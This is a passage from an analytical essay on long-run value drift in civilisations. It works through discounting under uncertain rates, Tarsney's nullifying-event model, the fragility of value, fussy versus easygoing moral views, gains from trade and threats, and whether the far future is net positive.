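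Averaging the rates goes wrong because the possible worlds do not all remain relevant for equally long. After ten million years, the founders' objective has almost certainly gone in any world where it could be replaced, so nearly all the remaining expected value lies in the world where it could not:

| Years from now | Expected alignment | Effective loss per million years | Chance that λ is zero, if the objective has survived |
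|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 1% |
| 1 million | 0.37 | 0.97 | 2.7% |
| 5 million | 0.017 | 0.40 | 60% |
| 10 million | 0.010 | 0.0045 | 99.6% |

The third column gives the current rate of loss, so 0.99 means expected alignment is falling by 0.99 parts per million each year.

Economists know this pattern from research on interest rates. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Weitzman (1998) asked how to value projects whose effects may last for centuries, such as slowing climate change. Nobody knows how productive investment will be by then. He imagined one future with miraculous new technology and another with crowding, pollution and disappointment. The two futures imply very different interest rates.

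His answer was to average the discount factors and not the rates. If possible rate λⱼ has probability pⱼ, the effective rate at time t is

R(t) = Σⱼ wⱼ(t)λⱼ, where wⱼ(t) = pⱼe^(−λⱼt) / Σᵢ pᵢe^(−λᵢt)

The ratio of the weight on rate j to the weight on the lowest rate, λ₁, is (pⱼ/p₁)e^(−(λⱼ − λ₁)t). As t grows, this ratio shrinks towards zero for every rate above the lowest. The effective rate therefore falls towards the lowest rate that has any probability. Weitzman's proof allows that rate to be zero.

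His method raised a puzzle, because another way of averaging uncertain interest rates looks just as reasonable and gives the opposite result. Gollier and Weitzman (2010), in *How Should the Distant Future be Discounted When Discount Rates are Uncertain?*, conclude that the puzzle disappears once people plan their consumption optimally, and that the long-run rate does fall to its lowest possible value. The puzzle doesn't arise when an objective is replaced suddenly, because e^(−λt) is then the probability that the objective is still in place rather than a price, and the rules of probability require averaging it over the possible values of λ.

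Weitzman's more relevant caveat is that if interest rates fluctuate around a long-run average, a low rate can last a long time but not forever, so his result holds for distant centuries but fails for still more distant millennia. A drift rate might behave the same way. Suppose the 1% chance is of a very stable civilisation whose objective lasts 100 million years on average. That possibility then contributes 1 million full years, about half of the new total, instead of 10 million. So the 1% chance dominates the total only if the objective is permanent, or at least lasts for most of the billion years.

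A forecaster who gives no special probability to λ = 0 still faces some of the problem. Suppose every rate between zero and one in a million is equally likely. Using only the average rate, one in two million, would give a total of 2 million full years. The correct expected total is about 7.5 million, rising to about 14 million if the horizon is a trillion years. With no horizon, it would be infinite. Weitzman later found a similar result for climate damage in *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Discounting*. If the rate of pure time preference has even an infinitesimal probability of being near zero, the expected discounted harm can approach infinity.

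### Tarsney's model of fading influence

Tarsney uses the same mathematics to ask whether trying to improve the far future can do more good than helping people now. In his example, a charity has a million dollars to spend. It could fund public health programmes in poor countries, which he estimates would save about 333 lives (10,000 years of healthy life), or research to reduce the risk that civilisation ends within the next thousand years.

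An *exogenous nullifying event* is anything that later cancels the effect of the research. It can be negative, such as a war that destroys the civilisation the research helped to save. It can also be positive, such as the arrival of another civilisation that would have filled the gap if humanity had died out. After either kind of event, it no longer matters whether the research succeeded. These events happen at a constant rate r, so the chance that none has happened by time t is e^(−rt). The expected value of the research is

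EV = p ∫ (vₑ + vₛn(t)) e^(−rt) dt

where p is the extra chance of survival that the money buys, vₑ is the value civilisation produces each year on Earth, vₛ is the value it produces each year around each star it has settled, and n(t) is the number of those stars. The integral starts a thousand years from now and runs for 10¹⁴ years, until the last stars burn out.

Tarsney deliberately picks numbers unfavourable to the research. He assumes that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for a thousand years, it would raise its chance of survival by one percentage point. A million dollars pays for about two trillionths of that labour, so p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He supposes that settlers spread at a tenth of the speed of light and that an average star supports 300 million people. The settled region is a growing sphere, so its volume grows with the cube of time. The number of stars in it also grows with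 the cube of time, but with a smaller multiplier once the settlers leave the Milky Way, because stars are much sparser outside it.

He also calculates what happens if people never leave the Solar System, with a horizon of 500 million years. One unit in this table is the good that the public health programmes would do:

| Nullifying events per year | With space settlement | Without it |
|---|---|---|
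| One in 100 | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| One in 1,000 | 0.00034 | 0.000012 |
| One in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.00012 |
| One in 100,000 | 33,000 | 0.0012 |
| One in a million | 47 million | 0.012 |
| One in 100 million | 450 billion | 1.2 |

With settlement, the research does more good than public health if r is below about 0.000135 a year, or one in 7,400. Without settlement, r must be below about one in 83 million a year, which Tarsney considers extremely demanding for a civilisation confined to one star. This second threshold depends on his pessimistic inputs, and would rise to about 0.006 a year if p were 10⁻¹⁰ and the Solar System produced a hundred times as much value as Earth does today.

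Small differences in r have such large effects because, with cubic growth, most of the value comes late. The integral of t³e^(−rt) is 6/r⁴, so a tenfold reduction in r can make the future ten thousand times as valuable. The effect is weaker while Earth supplies most of the value, and again when settlers reach the emptier space outside the galaxy. The discount eventually outweighs the growth, because exponential decay is faster than cubic growth. At one nullifying event per 100,000 years, 99% of the research's value arrives within about the first million years. Tarsney concludes that people may have good reason to care about the next thousands or millions of years, but much less about billions or trillions.

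Growth also makes drift reduce the total far more than the earlier illustrations suggest. They held v constant, and replacement at a rate of one in a million per year cut the total to a thousandth. If v grew with the cube of time for the full billion years, the same rate would cut it to about one 40-billionth, because the founders would have control while civilisation was small and lose it before nearly all the value became available.

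### When a change of values cancels an effort

Whether value drift counts as a nullifying event depends on what the original effort was for. Suppose campaigners persuade a society to protect animals. If a later regime abolishes the protection, and would have ruled in the same way without the campaign, its decision is a negative nullifying event. If a later movement would have won the protection anyway, its success is a positive one. In both cases, the campaign makes no difference from then on. A milder change, which still leaves animals treated somewhat better than they would have been without the campaign, only weakens the effect.

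For research on survival, a change of values is not a nullifying event by Tarsney's definition, because civilisation still exists where otherwise it might not. But if the forecaster ranks the new objective as worthless, keeping civilisation alive adds no value after the change, so the forecaster should replace e^(−rt) with e^(−(r + λ)t). If later objectives are worth something on average, part of the value remains, and survival can be worth a great deal even if nobody can preserve the founders' aims.

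Tarsney expects nullifying events to be more frequent for efforts to change values or institutions than for efforts to prevent extinction, because people can more easily undo such changes, or make them later if the first attempt fails. In his settlement model, raising the rate of these events, r, from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000 makes the same success ten thousand times less valuable. A campaign to improve values could still be the better choice if it were much more likely to succeed, or if lock-in protected its result. His model holds r constant, so it leaves out lock-in, which would make r fall sharply on a particular date.

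### Totals that rest on small probabilities

Tarsney does not claim to know r, the rate of nullifying events, so he works out what follows from giving favourable assumptions some chance of being true. Suppose a forecaster gives large-scale space settlement a one-in-a-thousand chance and, if it happens, gives r a one-in-a-thousand chance of being one in a million or less. The research is then worth at least 47 times as much as the public health programmes. Almost all of that value comes from a scenario with a probability of one in a million, and even in that scenario the money has only a 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance of making the difference.

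Many philosophers think something has gone wrong when a decision depends on tiny chances of enormous payoffs. They call this *fanaticism*. Tarsney suggests a rough test for it, which is to list the possible outcomes from worst to best, cut an equal probability off both ends, and see how much must be cut before the decision changes. In the drift example, cutting 1% off each end lowers the expected total from 11 million full years to about 1 million.

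A 1% chance is large enough to take seriously, since people sensibly insure against less likely events, but a much smaller chance of a permanent objective could also dominate the total. That chance contributes as much as everything else once it reaches about 1/(λT). With λ at one in a million, this threshold is 0.1% for a horizon of a billion years and one in 100 million for Tarsney's 10¹⁴ years. A forecaster could therefore make almost any small probability dominate by choosing a long enough horizon.

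The probabilities are also very hard to defend. Forecasters have no evidence for choosing between a one-in-a-hundred and a one-in-a-million chance of a permanent objective, although the choice changes the contribution to the total ten-thousandfold. Tarsney's most optimistic assumptions included settlement at 80% of the speed of light, to which he gave a chance of at least one in a hundred, and stars surrounded by computers that run happy minds, to which he gave at least one in a million. An anonymous reviewer told him that they might put the chance of these assumptions as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which he considered overconfident. Tarsney is probably right, but that does not establish which less extreme number to use.

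Wilkinson, in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that the expected total might not exist at all. He imagines life spreading into clusters so far apart that no disaster can reach all of them. Each cluster may die out or found new ones, and life in them could be good or bad on average. The total value x then has a probability distribution that behaves much like

p(x) = c/(d + |x|√|x|)

where c and d are constants. Very large totals are unlikely, but not unlikely enough. To find the expected value, a forecaster multiplies each total by its probability, and for large x the product shrinks only as fast as 1/√x. The good outcomes alone therefore add up to infinity, and the bad ones to minus infinity. Their sum is undefined. Giving this model even a small probability makes the whole forecast undefined too.

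In one of Wilkinson's cases, which concerns values directly, an activist can campaign for better political institutions, making it slightly more likely that lives in the very distant future are good on average. The campaign seems clearly better than doing nothing, but standard expected value theory does not rank it higher, because neither option has an expected value. Wilkinson looks for a stronger theory that can rank such options. Choosing a finite T, as in the illustrations here, also avoids the problem, but only by ruling out endless growth in advance.

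Founders can see some differences between futures without knowing the expected total. They can report, for example, a 99% chance of about a million full years and a 1% chance of a billion. That is more informative than the average of 11 million, which is close to neither outcome.

### Brief and lasting improvements

Ord's framework helps work out what a change is worth when the total is very uncertain. He describes four idealised ways to change a curve whose height corresponds to v(t)a(t) here. An *advancement* makes everything happen a fixed number of years earlier, and a *speed-up* makes everything happen faster by a fixed percentage. A *gain* adds the same amount of value at every moment, and an *enhancement* multiplies the value at every moment by the same factor.

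The difference in scale is easiest to see in the example of moral progress, where alignment starts at 0.1 and each generation closes 5% of the gap to 0.8. Here civilisation still ends on the same date whatever people do:

| Ord's term | Change to alignment | Worth in full years |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement | Progress comes 25 years early | 17.5 |
| Speed-up | Progress runs 1% faster | 3.5 |
| Gain | Alignment is 0.01 higher forever | 10 million |
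| Enhancement | Alignment is 1% higher, proportionally, forever | 8 million |

An advancement skips 25 years near the start and adds 25 years at the level reached by the end, so it is worth 25 times the difference between those levels. This doesn't grow with the length of the future. In the example, the speed-up is worth little because alignment is close to its limit for nearly the whole billion years anyway. An advancement can do harm if extinction also comes earlier, as it might if people destroyed themselves with a technology that progress had brought sooner. Civilisation would then lose 25 years at alignment 0.1, or 2.5 full years.

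Most real improvements also fade. Ord represents this with a decay curve d(t), which starts at 1 and falls as the effect wears off. If reformers raise alignment by 0.01 for one century, they add one full year. The same rise adds 10,000 full years if it fades at a rate of one in a million per year, and 10 million if it lasts for the whole billion years. Ord counts a change as *lasting* if its effect continues for at least about a tenth of humanity's future. By that standard, the rise that fades at one in a million per year is temporary, even though it takes about 693,000 years to lose half its effect.

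Ord also asks whether the improvement would have happened anyway. Suppose today's reformers raise alignment by 0.01, but others would have made the same change 200 years later. However long the better values last, the reformers have added only the equivalent of two years at full alignment. Ord thinks this is a serious challenge to many proposed enhancements. He thinks improvements in values made before a lock-in are the most likely to withstand it, since nobody could make them afterwards.

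In the progress example, raising today's alignment from 0.10 to 0.11 adds only about five full years if progress continues undisturbed, because later generations would have closed most of the gap without help. If lock-in comes after a century, 81% of the rise remains and becomes permanent. The same reform then adds about 8 million full years.

Reducing the risk of extinction in the near future has the same mathematical form as an enhancement, because it multiplies the expected value of everything that follows. Ord's example is an effort that raises the chance of survival from 80% to 81%, which multiplies the expected total by 81/80, or 1.0125. If alignment would otherwise stay at 0.1 forever, a permanent rise to 0.10125 would do as much good. When alignment is low, a small absolute improvement can therefore match a percentage point of survival. But the improvement is hard to make permanent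 because, unlike extinction, it could be reversed by any later generation unless something protects it.

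## How much value is lost when the steering objective is slightly wrong

The same change in values can lose far more value under one founder's ranking objective than under another's. Suppose their heirs come to care a little less about friendship and a little more about knowledge. One founder may think the heirs' worlds are 98% as good as the ones she planned, while another thinks they are nearly worthless.

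### When a small error costs little

Suppose a civilisation can push the world in many directions, such as towards more knowledge, more comfort or more wild land, but has a fixed budget. Its choice is a vector x of length at most 1. The founders rank choices by u·x, where u is a vector of length 1 pointing the way they would most like the world to go. Their heirs steer by w·x, where w also has length 1 and is at an angle θ to u.

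The heirs do best by spending the whole budget in their own direction, so they choose x = w. The founders score this u·w, which is cos θ, and they score their own favourite choice, x = u, at 1. Alignment is therefore

a = cos θ

| Angle between the objectives | Alignment | Share of value lost |
|---|---|---|
| 5° | 0.996 | 0.4% |
| 10° | 0.985 | 1.5% |
| 30° | 0.87 | 13% |
| 60° | 0.5 | 50% |
| 90° | 0 | 100% |

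For small angles the loss is about θ²/2, with θ in radians, so halving the angle cuts the loss to a quarter. In the earlier example of gradual drift, turns of only about 2.6° per generation in unrelated directions reduced expected alignment to 0.37 over 1,000 generations.

The loss is small mainly because the founders' ranking is a weighted sum, in which more of one good thing makes up for less of another, and less because the options form a ball. If both rankings are weighted sums, then for any set of options the founders lose at most the distance between the two sets of weights multiplied by the distance between the two rankings' favourite options. This limit can still be large if those two options are very far apart.

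### When it costs nearly everything

Yudkowsky thinks human values do not work like a weighted sum. *Value is Fragile*, an essay in the online collection Read the Sequences, argues that losing any one of several things would make the future worthless, even if everything else survived. A mind that kept every human value except boredom might relive one wonderful experience forever. A mind that cared about everything except conscious experience might go on making real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky isn't sure this is possible. He doesn't claim that every omission would make the future worthless. *In Praise of Boredom* gives a shortlist of sympathy, boredom and consciousness, and he thinks humans might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved just those three.

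Suppose a good life needs both novelty and pleasure. The heirs spend a share x of their budget on pleasure and the rest on novelty, and the founders score the outcome as 4x(1 − x). An even split scores 1, a 60 to 40 split scores 0.96, and even a 90 to 10 split scores 0.36. If the heirs forget novelty and spend the whole budget on pleasure, the score is 0.

Heirs can therefore get the objective "slightly wrong" by giving the founders' values somewhat different weights, which loses little, or by leaving one out, which may lose everything. Most of the changes that surveys record look like changes in weight. Even Pakistan and Australia, which have moved apart on obedience in children, each have many people on both sides. But surveys cover only what their designers thought to include, so the founders might not notice if their heirs dropped a value that nobody had ever needed to mention.

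Some imperfect objectives also lead people to correct them. Suppose a woman wants her brother to have a good life by his own standards. She surely misunderstands some of those standards, but few people would expect her to ruin his life if she became much wiser and more powerful. Her aim gives her a reason to find out where she is wrong. Yudkowsky's argument is more worrying if the heirs pursue a fixed description of the founders' values than if they still want to know what the founders meant.

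### One flaw in a good future

Moorhouse and MacAskill extend the idea of essential ingredients to whole civilisations. On many moral views, they suggest, the value of the future is roughly a product of separate factors such as happiness, freedom and diversity. A galaxy of happy, free clones might then be worth little because it lacks diversity. An example in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), which collects the series their essay belongs to, has six factors:

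0.94 × 0.98 × 0.03 × 0.89 × 0.99 × 0.87 ≈ 0.021

A forecaster who averaged the factors would get 0.78 and call this a good future, while one who multiplied them would call it almost worthless. Raising the third factor to 1 would increase the product to 0.71.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also draw each factor at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The expected product of N factors is then 2⁻ᴺ, or about 0.03 for five factors. In the five-factor case, three-quarters of futures score below 0.034, and only one in a thousand scores above 0.48. If 0.48 is the best anyone could realistically hope for, only about 1.5% of futures achieve at least half of that.

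These results assume that the five factors are independent. If a civilisation that gets one thing right tends to get the others right too, good futures are more common. In the extreme case, where a single draw sets all five factors, the expected product is 1/6, more than five times as high as when the factors are independent.

The case for multiplying rests partly on an analogy with individual lives. Someone with good friends, money and physical health who suffers from severe depression may be closer in well-being to an average person than to the happiest. Moorhouse and MacAskill also point out that people with many different moral views see a catastrophe in the present world. Opponents of abortion point to more than 70 million abortions a year, environmentalists to mass extinction, and cosmopolitans to millions of children dying from easily preventable diseases. Most people live with these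 things without thinking that the world has lost most of its potential value. The examples are good evidence that people can fail to notice a serious flaw in their civilisation, but weaker evidence for multiplication, since a very serious flaw can still leave most of a world's value in place.

### Rankings with and without a ceiling

To compare moral views, Moorhouse and MacAskill give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future, defined as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, a value of 1. A future is worth 0.3 if it is as good as a gamble with a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. They call a future "mostly great" if it is worth more than 0.5. A fussy view is one on which mostly great futures would have a probability below about 1%, assuming people tried no harder than they do today to bring about whatever is best.

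On the simplest fussy views, value has no upper limit and is a sum of the resources that people put to good use, weighted by how good each use is. Even on these views, heirs can lose nearly all the value they could have achieved. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible. Settling every reachable galaxy wouldn't be enough either, because some uses of matter and energy may be far better than others. If the best use produced a thousand times as much value as ordinary happy lives with the same resources, a universe full of ordinary happy lives would achieve only a thousandth of the possible value.

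Nobody knows whether the best uses are that much better. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite a survey in which over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This suggests that the intensity of experiences has a long tail, but the survey only covers remembered human experiences, and the argument depends on minds that nobody has built.

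A slightly wrong objective may lose less value under a ranking with a ceiling, since a civilisation might get close to the ceiling with a fraction of the available resources. This depends on what the ceiling applies to. If it applies to the value of the whole universe, including any aliens, humanity can probably change the total only very slightly. A smooth curve is almost straight over such a small range, so humanity's contribution counts almost as it would without a ceiling.

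If the ceiling applies only to the difference humanity makes, the result depends on how the view combines good and bad things. Let G be the amount of good, B the amount of bad, and f(x) = 1 − e⁻ˣ, a curve that rises towards 1 but never reaches it. A view could apply the curve to each separately, or subtract first and then apply it:

separately: V = f(G) − f(B)

jointly: V = f(G − B)

A society with 10 units of good and 1 of bad scores 0.37 on the separate view and 0.9999 on the joint view. A society with 5 units of good and nothing bad scores 0.99 on both. The separate view is therefore much more sensitive to bads. Moorhouse and MacAskill calculate that if a single happy star system provides half the maximum possible value, one star system's worth of bad could remove more than half the value of a civilisation that has settled every reachable star.

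Only the joint view is easygoing. On this view, a future with a million galaxies of good things and a million galaxies of equally bad things is no better than extinction, because the good and the bad cancel out. Adding one happy star system would make that future mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this hard to believe, and conclude that few plausible views are easygoing.

### The case for being easygoing

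Many people would say that they want people to be free, safe and happy, and don't much mind what those people do with their lives. Moorhouse and MacAskill's *common-sense utopia* would satisfy this view. In it, a hundred billion people live wonderfully happy lives on Earth or elsewhere, free to do nearly anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. If this is nearly as good as a future can be, the heirs' values could drift a long way without the future losing much by the founders' standards.

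In reply, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a society could fit this description and still get something important wrong without its citizens noticing. It might own digital minds as property, or give them votes and soon find that they outnumbered everyone else. It might ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, as most countries now ban recreational drugs. Its people might spend their lives in simple bliss when achievement and friendship were what mattered, or the reverse. Moorhouse and MacAskill also suspect that an imagined utopia seems nearly perfect, as the next promotion does, because people notice how much more they could have only after they get what they wanted.

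This shows that many moral views could find fault with common-sense utopia, but it doesn't show that someone with an easygoing view has misunderstood it. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their conclusion is not intuitively obvious. If it is right, people should often prefer a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction to a guaranteed future that sounds wonderful. Someone who has thought carefully about the scale of the universe and would still refuse that gamble has good evidence that their view is easygoing. They could still be wrong if there are moral facts, or if further reflection would change their mind.

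A forecaster who is unsure which view to use might average them. Suppose common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on a view with no ceiling on value and 0.8 on each of two views with one. With equal credence in all three, the average is 0.53, so this future barely counts as mostly great. But this method assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is the same on every view. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Someone using this method would have had to cut the weight of the view without a ceiling to less than a billionth of what it was, which Moorhouse and MacAskill consider absurd. The methods they find more plausible give that view more influence and make the combined ranking fussy.

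### What trade could save

Even founders with a fussy view do not need all their heirs to share it. A millionaire who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait can acquire most of them while owning a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because other people value the coins less than the money he offers. Forethought argues that groups with different moral views could make similar deals. If most people wanted a common-sense utopia and a minority wanted as much happiness as possible, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy. Both would get nearly everything they wanted, even if the minority had little power at the start.

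Groups can also share the same resources. People who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom could agree to create minds that were both blissful and wise. And if most people were indifferent to digital minds, those who cared about them might secure much better treatment for them in exchange for little. With trade, a civilisation's average values could drift far from the founders' without much loss, as long as someone with something to offer still held the founders' values.

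Trade helps much less when both sides want to use every galaxy but disagree about how. A group with 1% of the resources would then get about 1% of what it wanted, with or without a deal. Similar values may even reduce the gains from trade. For example, two people who want to fill the universe with worship of different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

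Power must also be spread widely enough for someone to represent the founders' view, since a small ruling group might not include anyone who holds it. Under majority rule, voters might ban something they care little about but a minority values above everything else. The timing of the bargain also matters, because poor people may trade distant galaxies for comfort at home but want the galaxies as well once they are rich.

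Threats are a more serious problem. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless people who do care hand over resources. The people who care lose whether they pay or refuse. Suppose a society spends a share q of its resources on carrying out threats and the rest on good things, and each unit of resources spent on threats does w times as much harm as a unit spent well does good. The total is

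V = (1 − q) − wq

which falls to zero when q = 1/(1 + w). MacAskill estimates that bad things such as suffering deserve 4 to 10 times as much weight as good things. If a unit of resources produces equal amounts of either, threats would cancel all the good once they used between 9% and 20% of resources. If w were 100, 1% would be enough.

Forethought expects that if people prevented such threats, trade would produce a mostly great future on every type of view it considers except those without a ceiling. If even a small but meaningful share of resources went to carrying out threats, the easygoing joint view would probably still be satisfied, as long as it didn't weigh bad things too heavily, but most of the others would not. The essay says it is not based on in-depth study of threats. Little public research on them exists, partly because writing about threats could encourage people to make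 them.

### An estimate of 5 to 10%

MacAskill now expects a surviving civilisation to achieve 5 to 10% of its potential, up from his earlier estimate of less than 1%, because of the prospects for agreement and trade. Both numbers are his judgement of how likely people are to aim at a narrow target or reach it by bargaining, not the result of a calculation.

The estimate is also an average over very different futures. A 7% chance of a near-perfect future, with almost nothing otherwise, has about the same expected value as a guaranteed future that is 7% as good as it could be. The first case would better fit a fussy view, on which few futures come close to the best and most fall far short.

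Whether surviving futures achieve 1% or 10% of their potential matters a great deal for deciding what to work on. If humanity has an 80% chance of survival and surviving futures achieve 10% of their potential in expectation, MacAskill calculates that perfecting those futures would be worth 36 times as much as making survival certain. Making survival certain would be worth the same as raising that 10% to 12.5%. If surviving futures achieve 1% in expectation, the same calculation gives 396 times instead of 36. These figures compare the sizes of the two problems but don't account for how hard each is to solve, which MacAskill regards as the strongest argument against his emphasis on quality.

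### Whether drift could make the total negative

In the ball example, the founders' score becomes negative only if the heirs' objective turns more than 90° away from theirs. Random drift is unlikely to turn it much further. In n dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions averages zero and is typically about 1/√n in size. With 10,000 dimensions, a random objective would deliver roughly plus or minus 1% of the achievable value.

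Brauner and Grosse-Holz make a similar argument in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. Future agents could want what we would want after careful reflection, the exact opposite, or things we would regard as neutral. There are so many possible preferences that neutral ones are much more likely than opposite ones. Future agents will also have more time, knowledge and intelligence for moral reflection than people do now, so if they care about it, their preferences should move closer to those we would reach by careful reflection. They conclude that a future in which humanity settles space is good in expectation on most views that judge the world by the welfare of those in it.

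Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge that agents with neutral aims can do great harm as a side effect. People built factory farms because they wanted meat, not because they wished to hurt animals. Future agents might likewise create vast numbers of digital workers or simulated minds without considering their welfare. Brauner and Grosse-Holz hope that even a little concern would do a lot of good, because minds designed to be happy could produce far more welfare from the same resources than workers would lose through accidental suffering. When they extrapolated from the present world, total welfare was positive if they weighted each animal by its number of neurons, but negative if they used the square root of that number, which gives small wild animals more influence.

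A critic of Brauner and Grosse-Holz's article accepts that future people may be better informed but doubts that this makes the future good. The critic argues that any civilisation that spreads through space will probably have a strong bias in favour of existence and expansion, whether or not careful reflection supports it. Such a civilisation might try to help other beings by making more of them, and create intense suffering in the process. In one rough estimate, Brauner and Grosse-Holz assumed that future agents would spend 40 times as many resources on aims we would endorse as on opposite aims. The critic thinks the ratio should be at most 10. Neither ratio has much evidence behind it, but the lower one would reverse the estimate's conclusion that humanity would relieve more suffering elsewhere in the universe than it caused.

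They also disagree about whether future agents will protect beings who have no power. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect moral concern to keep widening. The critic replies that someone who made the same forecast in 1921 would have missed factory farming, and that digital minds may be even harder to sympathise with than animals. *The Future Might Not Be So Great* (Anthis, 2022) lists arguments for both outcomes, including that beings who can suffer may usually be able to protect themselves, and that most of them may instead be small, strange minds that somebody else controls. Anthis also shows that factory farming can support either side. It is compatible with the view that people mostly want good things if it is an unintended side effect, but it is evidence that they are willing to do harm if they could end it and choose not to.

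The remaining disagreement is about whether good is harder to produce than bad. Yudkowsky's argument makes a negative total more likely, because a good future might need many ingredients at once, while pain is bad on its own. Suppose that a future needs five ingredients to be worth 1, that each has an independent 50% chance of surviving, and that every future missing at least one is worth −0.1 because of the suffering in it. Then only one future in 32 is good, and the expected total is about −0.07, even though no agent in the example wants to cause suffering. The example is too pessimistic about futures that lack consciousness, since they contain no suffering. Someone who thinks only happiness is good can also reject the premise that a good future needs many ingredients, since happiness might be as simple to produce as pain.

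Anthis scored each argument on his list by how strongly it pointed towards a good or bad future, then combined the scores in several ways. The total was highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40% and weakly positive 30%, and was almost never highly positive. Even someone who has settled on a weight for every argument can therefore get a different sign by adding them up differently. The percentages are not probabilities that the future will be good or bad.
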